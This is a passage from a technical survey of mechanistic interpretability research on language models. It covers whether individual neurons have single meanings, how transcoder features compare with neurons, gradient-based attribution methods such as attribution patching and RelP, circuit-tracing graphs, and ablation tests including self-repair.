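A possible reason, based on the control, is that random layers scramble the vector for "secretaries" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features from random networks mostly activated on one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those from trained networks activated on more tokens in later layers. Autoencoders therefore find something extra in trained models, but the average description score often does not reflect it.

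### What a neuron's main job is

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activations. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, the median neuron Anthropic examined scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The three studies used different models, tools and criteria, so the gap between their results does not reflect differences in the neurons alone.

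The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the cutoff determines whether it counts as having one job or several related ones. The audit tool also wrongly treated some of this neuron's activations as unrelated, because it used only the preceding text and the word "boat" was about to appear. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and found that, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata treats all these figures as a rough guide.

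Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. Superposition would instead put unrelated concepts on one neuron because they rarely occur together. Recordings from training can distinguish the two explanations. A plausible chain of associations made up afterwards is not enough, because people can find one between almost any two topics.

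The image classifier InceptionV1 provides a more direct test. Its last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons, which had seemed to be evidence of superposition. Cammarata reports that changing the architecture, while keeping the same model size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore did not cause the mixtures in the original layer. Architecture also matters in language models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained one in which only the strongest neurons in each layer remain active, and its neurons were highly monosemantic (a monosemantic neuron responds to one thing).

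### Weak activations and predictions from descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, tests whether a model needs its weak activations. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward layer in such a model is split into many separate blocks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

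Weak activations may still matter despite the small average rise, because most tokens are easy to predict and a large effect on a few difficult ones could disappear in the average. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier attempt to make neurons readable, using an activation function that discouraged superposition but made the model worse. An extra normalisation step restored the performance, but Anthropic came to suspect that it did so partly by letting superposition back in through smaller activations.

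Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

AI research agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, when the alternatives were random text. This is easier than telling a matching passage from a near miss, such as one with a plural noun that is not the subject.

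The simulation test is more demanding because it uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues removed the neuron, substituted the predicted activations, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The predictions repaired 73% of the restorable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was restorable (invented numbers), the predictions would recover about 0.0058, or 58% of the total increase. The result applies only where activations are high, so it does not show that descriptions can predict weak activations.

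The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They would be unlikely to manage this with an entirely wrong description of a neuron, but they could with a description that covered only one of several functions, since the text has to trigger only that one.

### One output for unrelated inputs

A neuron can fire on unrelated texts and still add the same thing to the residual stream each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John), and both times it adds "John" to the residual stream.

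This neuron's automatic description, from the collection by Choi and colleagues, covers when it activates and does not mention John. Its gate is also open only when its activation is negative, so the relevant words are those its output vector suppresses.

Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron that fires on many different Johns can still have the single output "John". However, the J-lens ranks single tokens, so a count that depends on it may miss a second concept that has no one-word name.

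They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Researchers had doubted this, partly because the logit lens works poorly in early layers. If the meaning is stable, one dictionary can describe output vectors from both layer 10 and layer 20, which makes it easier to trace a concept between layers.

Facts were more spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so no single neuron held it. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, which means a distributed fact can still be interpreted by reading all of them.

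### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with single neurons and found that many of the features are close copies of single neurons. They first worked out which input direction makes a gated neuron fire strongly. When the gate and up values are both large and positive, the activation is roughly their product, and the neuron responds most to inputs along w_gate + w_up. When the up value is negative, the direction is w_up − w_gate. Because each sign of the up value has its own input direction, they treated each neuron as two features.

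A "neuron feature" is a transcoder feature whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features typically made up about half of all feature activations in late layers, but few in early ones. They were also more reliable than the other features. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, they accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder's gradients and those of the real layer. For most dictionary sizes, more than half of the features that reappeared after retraining were neuron features.

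Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoders as replacements for the whole layer. They kept only the strongest neurons and trained one linear correction for their combined output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones than a transcoder did, although the transcoder reproduced the layer's output vector more accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore has little effect on the next word.

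In the same comparison, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but they became noticeably harder to interpret when the examples came from the full range of activations. They were also poor at picking out specific two-word phrases. Across 1,500 such phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons and 20.1% for neurons in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4.

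In another case, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 were active, and none was dedicated to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the concept. They treat this as preliminary evidence that some polysemanticity is real and that learned features can resolve it.

Another method, *DUNE* (2026), splits a polysemantic unit into several subunits that sum to the original, which avoids reconstruction error. In tests on small Gemma and Qwen models, it split the entries of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the stream, not the hidden neurons discussed here.

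### The number of neurons per token

Goodfire's 2.9% figure comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, turned it into a fixed budget and asked how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to stay within it. The share of neurons fell with size in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose:

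| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to explain one token, even if every description is correct. But explaining one choice takes far fewer neurons than predicting text in general. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement. The fixed budget is also stricter for large models because their losses are lower. With invented losses as an example, it allows a loss of 3.0 to rise by 0.087 but a loss of 2.0 to rise by only 0.058. Part of the increase in the table may therefore come from the tighter limit.

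The reply also questions Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If its neurons are counted, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the budget.

Routers may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, the neurons there have little else to respond to. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The same may not hold for Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

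### Dependence on the test text

All these percentages also depend on the texts that researchers feed the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that ordinary text is the wrong text for judging Goodfire's claims, because people want interpretability most when a model does something unexpected. They suggest testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. They also propose that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

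Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT changed from one dataset to the next, which gives this objection some support. More tests are still needed, but the objection does not show that neurons would fail them. The same tests would be useful for learned features, which also come from a particular collection of text.

### Firing, effect, sparsity and describability

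Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different properties. Consider again the invented neuron that reaches 9 on "parties" in contracts and 1.5 on every other plural subject, and suppose that its output vector favours "have" over "has":

| Property | Question | Answer for this neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Firing | Do the texts that activate it have one thing in common? | Contracts at the top of the range, plural subjects across all of it |
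| Effect | Does it add one concept? | Yes, a preference for plural verbs |
| Sparsity | Can the model do without its weak activations? | Perhaps on average, but they may affect the verb in the running sentence |
| Describability | Does a short description predict when it fires? | "Parties to a contract" predicts the strong activations and misses the weak ones |

The neuron could count as clean in Cammarata's audit, pass the test against random text and add only one concept, but keeping only the strongest activations might remove it from the running sentence. The older case against neurons relied mostly on when they fire, while much of the 2026 case for them relies on their effects or on strong activations, so both can be right about the same neuron.

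For the running sentence, neurons are a sensible starting point because using them requires no second model and leaves no reconstruction error. Learned features are worth adding where several polysemantic neurons are active together, as with "red", or where the concept is a specific phrase. Learned features need their own checks, such as whether the same feature appears after retraining and whether a random network produces a similar one.

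## Tracing an output back through neurons and heads

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, each with its own activation at every token, so the prompt "The secretaries near the cars" produces about 2.3 million activations. To explain why the model chooses "have" as the next word, we must find the few activations that matter to that choice before reading any neuron descriptions. Activation patching would measure each activation's effect exactly, but it needs a separate run of the model for each one, while gradients can estimate all the effects at once.

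### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast substitute for activation patching, runs the model on a sentence and on its partner, here "The secretary near the cars". One backward pass from the original sentence then gives the gradient of the logit difference for every neuron and head:

estimated change = gradient × (activation in the partner − activation in the original)

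A head's output is a vector, so for heads the product is a dot product. Here are three neurons at "cars" (all numbers invented):

| Neuron | Plural subject | Singular subject | Gradient | Estimated change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.40 | −1.40 | −1.30 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −1.05 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron C has the largest gradient but scores zero, because its activation is the same in both sentences. It may favour "have" everywhere, but it can't explain why the verb changes with the subject. The estimate for A is close, but the estimate for B is too small by a factor of seven.

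Suppose B adds 0.65b − 0.1b² to the logit difference when its activation is b. At b = 3 the gradient is only 0.05, which makes B look unimportant. In the singular sentence, where b = 0, the gradient is 0.65 and the estimated effect is 1.95, nearly twice the true effect of 1.05. The same neuron can therefore look unimportant or far too important, depending on which sentence we use to compute the gradient.

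Errors of this size occur in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between parts of a model. The estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects and explained only 27% of the variation in them.

The curvature usually comes from the rest of the network rather than from the neuron itself, as Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, showed by comparing the two. The curvature of the whole path to the output differed from the neuron's own by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction measures the curvature of the whole path, at the cost of one more backward pass:

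corrected estimate = gradient × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

where δ is the change in activation. For neuron B, the curvature is −0.2 and δ is −3, so the second term is −0.90 and the corrected estimate is −1.05. This matches exactly only because the invented curve has no higher-order terms.

The ratio of the second term to the first can also be used to identify unreliable estimates. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and for B the ratio is 0.90 / 0.15 = 6. In Pythia-410M, flagging parts with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all parts, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

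The next table shows the average error for the five most important parts, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
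| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well for names in Llama but barely helps with facts. In Pythia, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. In cases like the last two, exact patching of a shortlist is safer than any of these estimates.

### Integrated gradients on activations

Averaging the gradient over several points also reduces the error. Marks and colleagues adapted integrated gradients to internal parts. They keep the original sentence as input, move one activation in equal steps from its value in the partner to its value in the original, and average the gradients along the way. For neuron B, ten steps give an average gradient of 0.32 and a score of 0.32 × 3 = 0.96, close to the true 1.05. (The score is positive because it measures what the plural value adds.)

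A version that needs less compute moves the input embeddings from one sentence to the other, so a single path gives gradients for every layer. It then multiplies each part's average gradient by the total change in that part's activation. Arora and colleagues point out that this is accurate only when the activation changes at a steady rate along the path. Suppose a neuron stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where its gradient is 1.0, and rises to 2 in the second half, where its gradient is 0.2. Its contribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, but multiplying the total change by the average gradient gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. An older method called conductance avoids this error by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change at that step, but recent benchmarks don't include it.

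### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. This coefficient is computed by taking the gradient through a locally linear copy of the model. The copy freezes the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the nonlinear factor in SiLU, and it halves the gradient wherever two values multiply. It gives the same output as the original model on the text being studied.

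In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 100 sentence pairs from the name task and compared the scores with exact activation patching. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, an unusually bad case for gradients, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. RelP also requires users to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

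Because the relevance rules alter the gradient, any circuit that RelP finds needs testing in the original model.

### How many neurons agreement needs

Jafari and colleagues also traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 learned features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Many researchers had concluded from results like this that neurons were too numerous to trace.

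Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons used the wrong units. Earlier work treated each entry of a feed-forward layer's output vector as a neuron, but each entry mixes contributions from thousands of hidden neurons. The activation function, which encourages neurons to take on distinct meanings, is applied to the hidden neurons but not to these entries.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence, including ones like "The secretaries near the cars" and ones with relative clauses. For each kind, they averaged scores over 300 training pairs, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

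Two measures show how good a circuit is. Both use ablation to an average activation and the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one (invented numbers):

| Units that keep their normal activations | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| All | 3.0 |
| None | 0.2 |
| Only the circuit | 2.7 |
| All except the circuit | 0.5 |

circuit faithfulness = (2.7 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.89

circuit completeness = (0.5 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 0.11

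A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because the score is low when little of the behaviour survives without the circuit, which is the desired result. The measure is unrelated to attribution completeness. A circuit can have high faithfulness but a poor completeness score if the model contains a second set of neurons that can do the same job.

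With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of layer-output entries with similar scores, though sparse autoencoder features still needed somewhat fewer units. RelP eliminated this remaining difference, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. It also needed only one backward pass for scoring, compared with ten for integrated gradients. Hidden neurons also had an advantage over layer outputs in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

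The figure of 200 covers only part of the mechanism. The circuit was chosen from neurons alone, so the attention heads kept working during the test and could still carry the subject's number to the last position.

The scores fit the three steps that Yao and colleagues described for pythia-1b. At the subject and the preposition, the top neurons are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether nouns are singular or plural. At the last token, most are in late layers and relate to the form of the verb. The layer-19 neuron that goes negative on plural subjects appears at all three positions, with scores of 0.151 at the subject, 0.037 at the preposition and 0.091 at the last token.

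Most real text has no matched partner, so Arora and colleagues repeated the scoring with a baseline of zero for every activation. Hidden neurons again gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. But a zero baseline changes what the scores measure, so a natural partner is worth using when one exists. With a zero baseline, neuron C from the first table would score 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 instead of 0, even though it doesn't distinguish plural subjects from singular ones.

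### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues applied the version without partners to the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which has an unstated step. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They used the sum of the five highest logits as the target and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of it. They also removed 12 neurons that appeared for every dataset and at many positions, which left 257. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

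They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering every group except "state" changed the model's first choice in a way that matched the group's label. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

These results show that the groups can redirect the answer. They are weaker evidence of what the groups do normally, because the researchers chose the neurons by hand and a factor of −4 pushes activations far from their usual values. A test of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 used a milder range, from zero to twice its normal activation. For most of 50 questions about different cities, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

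### Scoring connections and pruning the graph

A list of important neurons doesn't show which ones influence which. To score a connection, or edge, Arora and colleagues first use RelP to estimate how much of a target neuron's activation comes from a source neuron. They then multiply that share by the target's own score:

flow = (contribution of source to target / activation of target) × score of target

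As an invented example, suppose a late neuron has an activation of 2.0 and a score of 0.6, and an earlier neuron supplies 0.6 of that 2.0. The earlier neuron supplies 30% of the activation, so the flow along this connection is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 of the target output.

A gradient from one neuron to another normally includes every path between them. If the first neuron also affects the second through a third, the score for the direct connection would include that indirect effect, and the graph would show it twice. Blocking the gradient at the feed-forward layers in between leaves only the direct effect.

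The pruning step keeps the largest connections and drops any neuron that has lost all its inputs or all its outputs. When pruning started from the top 1,000 neurons for agreement, direct effects gave better circuits than total effects or integrated gradients, reaching a circuit faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 connections. That is far too many connections to read, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even the neurons alone are too numerous without some way of grouping them.

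### Attribution graphs built on transcoders

Using learned features in place of neurons can make a graph easier to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. A companion paper led by Jack Lindsey used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Arora and colleagues took their question about Dallas from that paper.

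The replacement model is a rough copy. For an 18-layer model, the version with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. When explaining a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term at each layer and position to make up the difference. If a real layer adds 1.0 to "have" minus "has" and the transcoder reproduces 0.7 (invented numbers), the error term adds the other 0.3. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt.

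The corrected model now gives exactly the same output as the original. The input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, so each edge has a definite value:

edge = activation of source × weight from source to target

The weight adds up all the direct routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Pruning then removes nodes and edges with little direct or indirect influence on the output. With the usual settings, this leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers still group similar features by hand.

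The error terms guarantee the exact match in output, so the match is not evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues test the graphs by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both last digits were 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, as if both last digits were 6, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues describe most of their results as qualitatively consistent with the graphs, with some deviations.

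Tracing backwards also stops at any error term, because error terms have no incoming edges. In a review on Neuronpedia, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that many graphs contain too many of these terms to trace the important circuits. Graphs made of neurons have no error terms, but they usually have more parts to interpret.

As with token scores, freezing the attention patterns hides why a head attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why "National" had almost no influence in their graph of the 18-layer model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word may have mainly affected where the heads attended.

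Their interventions also keep the attention patterns fixed, so they don't reveal the missing part either. Arora and colleagues freeze attention when they compute RelP scores, but their steering tests run the original model and let attention respond. Researchers need a separate method to explain the attention itself, such as Kamath and colleagues' use of feature pairs.

### Which scores locate circuits best

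*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares scoring methods on the same models and the same four tasks: the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The circuits consist of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the connections between them. Everything outside the circuit gets its activation from a partner prompt.

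One of the benchmark's measures is the average distance between circuit faithfulness and 1 over circuits of all sizes. A score of 0 is perfect. The measure gives equal weight to every size, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections determine only about 1% of the score. It is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants a very small circuit. The last row of this table comes from a later competition on the same benchmark:

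| Scoring method | GPT-2, names | Qwen 2.5, names | Qwen 2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching of parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients along the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
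| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Scoring connections works much better than scoring parts, partly because including a part means including all its outgoing connections. Mueller and colleagues found that integrated gradients along the inputs did best on average across their models and tasks.

Exact patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen. It was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain some of the poor result. It also measures the effect of each connection alone, whereas a circuit test removes thousands together. Two connections that can replace each other would both get low scores, even though removing both could destroy the behaviour. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also warns that accurate estimates for single parts don't imply a faithful circuit.

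*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports modest improvements from the competition. One team averaged the scores from four methods. Another removed connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training examples, and changed how it selected the rest. The second team's method matched or beat the best earlier results on several tasks, but it did worse than plain attribution patching of connections on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 0.45 against 0.09 (lower is better).

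Arora and colleagues later ran RelP on the benchmark's five Llama task sets. It averaged 0.08, the same as plain attribution patching, though they describe it as the best method. Integrated gradients did worse, scoring 0.10 along the inputs and 0.16 along the activations. For whole heads and layers in Llama, an ordinary gradient with a matched partner is therefore hard to beat. The evidence for RelP comes mainly from the experiments with single neurons.

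### From one prompt to a general claim

A graph for "The secretaries near the cars" is a local explanation. It would look the same whether one of its neurons responds to all plural subjects or only to words for office workers. Hanna and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces". A trace can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general.

The agreement circuits support a broader claim because they are averaged over 300 pairs and predict the effect on new pairs. But the new pairs follow the same templates, so a claim about English agreement in general also needs tests on other sentence structures and on ordinary text, like those Yao and colleagues ran on pythia-1b.

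Another approach is to study the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt when the path between the features runs only through the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights are misleading because they link features that are never active together. They therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how active the source feature is when the target is active, which revealed more connections that made sense. But the adjustment can also make a tiny weight look important, and it works poorly for connections that suppress a feature.

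The third option is to compute scores for the same units over a family of related prompts. Arora and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each final digit, they found at least one neuron whose attribution scores separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. For sums ending in 2, a neuron in layer 28 had a separation score of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

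They also looked for neurons that tracked remainders after division by numbers other than 10. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the scores stayed close to chance, so the search doesn't find whatever pattern one looks for. The neurons' automatic descriptions would not have led anyone to the last-digit pattern. For example, the description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 is about the format of years in texts on US presidents and history, so someone who saw that neuron in a graph for 40 + 57 would have little reason to connect it with the last digit.

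## Testing a proposed mechanism by intervention

The scores for agreement circuits suggest that, in the running sentence, middle-layer neurons detect that "secretaries" is plural, an attention head carries this information to "cars", and late neurons at that position make "have" more likely. Interventions can test this account, but each kind tests something different, and it is easy to claim more than the result supports.

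### Ablation and its controls

Ablation tests whether the model needs a part, and the answer depends on what replaces the part's activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation uses its average over many texts, and resampled ablation uses its value on another text, picked at random. Suppose that each unit of activation adds 0.3 to "have" minus "has" for two neurons at "cars" (all numbers invented):

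| Neuron | Activation here | Activation on other texts | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.0 | Always 5.0 | −1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracks the subject's number | 2.0 | 2.0 or −1.5, equally often | −0.60 | −0.53 | 0 or −1.05 |

Zero ablation makes the constant neuron look more important, as a zero baseline does in attribution. Mean ablation corrects this, but it gives the other neuron an activation of 0.25, which that neuron never has on real text. Resampling uses only activations from real text, but its results vary between draws, so it requires many draws. Each draw also brings in unrelated information from the text it was taken from.

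If ablating a part lowers the logit difference, the intact model depends on that part for these inputs. The part may not be specific to agreement, however, because removing something that every task needs would also harm verb agreement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two controls to separate these cases. They removed the same number of randomly chosen parts of the same types and, separately, the circuits of other tasks.

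They studied six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing random parts. But when the parts were whole heads and feed-forward layers, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage, largely because the circuits shared most of their feed-forward layers. The average difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for circuits from integrated gradients and 5.4 for those from RelP.

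Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from prompt to prompt. A task's circuit typically contained only about 4% of the neurons that were important on any one prompt, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and layers. To show that the agreement neurons in Llama are specific to agreement, researchers should therefore also remove the neurons found for another task and check that this impairs verb agreement less.

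### Redundancy and self-repair

An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose two parts, a and b, both signal a plural subject, and the output needs only one of them:

y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 for each part |
| Remove a | y = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, no change |
| Remove b | y = min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, no change |
| Remove both | y falls from 1 to 0 |
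| Integrated gradients, with both parts starting from 0 | 0.5 for each part |

Integrated gradients detects redundant parts only if it raises them together, as it does with a and b. The slope for each is 1 until both reach 0.5 and 0 after that, which averages 0.5. If only a moved and b stayed at 1, the slope would be 0 all the way and a would get a score of 0.

GPT-2 has a similar case in the name task, which Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found by cutting three connections in the full model:

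| Connections cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Someone who tested the connections one at a time would have dismissed all three. The damaged model scores below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, so it tends to prefer the wrong name. The three connections form a chain from the input through a feed-forward layer and a head to the output. Cutting one link should break the chain, so the extra damage from the second cut suggests that the connections also work through other routes.

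In these examples, the spare route is already active. Later layers can also change what they do after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts during training. To measure this for single heads, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the right token's logit without passing through later parts, with the change after resampled ablation:

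self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

In their example, a head's direct effect is 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found self-repair across several model families on ordinary text, including in heads in the last layer, where hardly anything remains to compensate. Part of the explanation is normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual-stream vector shorter, so normalisation divides everything else by a smaller number and increases the remaining contributions. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no later part responds,

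change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5 (invented numbers), the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in the divisor therefore offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Some of the rest comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write and have less to cancel once a head is removed.

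The choice of ablation matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect was positive. Self-repair also varies widely between tokens and sometimes exceeds the original effect, so no fixed correction can account for it.

If ablating one part does not change the model's behaviour, that shows only that the model can produce the behaviour without it. Researchers can find out whether the intact model was using the part by ablating it together with its suspected substitutes, or by holding later parts at their original activations when they ablate it. Kamath and colleagues used the second approach by fixing the other heads' attention patterns.

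### Patching in both directions

Activation patching with a partner sentence is a narrower test than ablation. It tests whether a part carries the information that differs between the two inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two directions of patching. Noising puts the partner's activation into the original run to test whether the part is necessary. Denoising puts the original activation into the partner's run to test whether the part is sufficient.

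The two can give opposite answers. Let a and b both be 1 for the original sentence and 0 for its partner, and patch only a:

| How the parts combine | Noising: output falls from 1 to | Denoising: output rises from 0 to |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough, min(1, a + b) | 1 (no change) | 1 |
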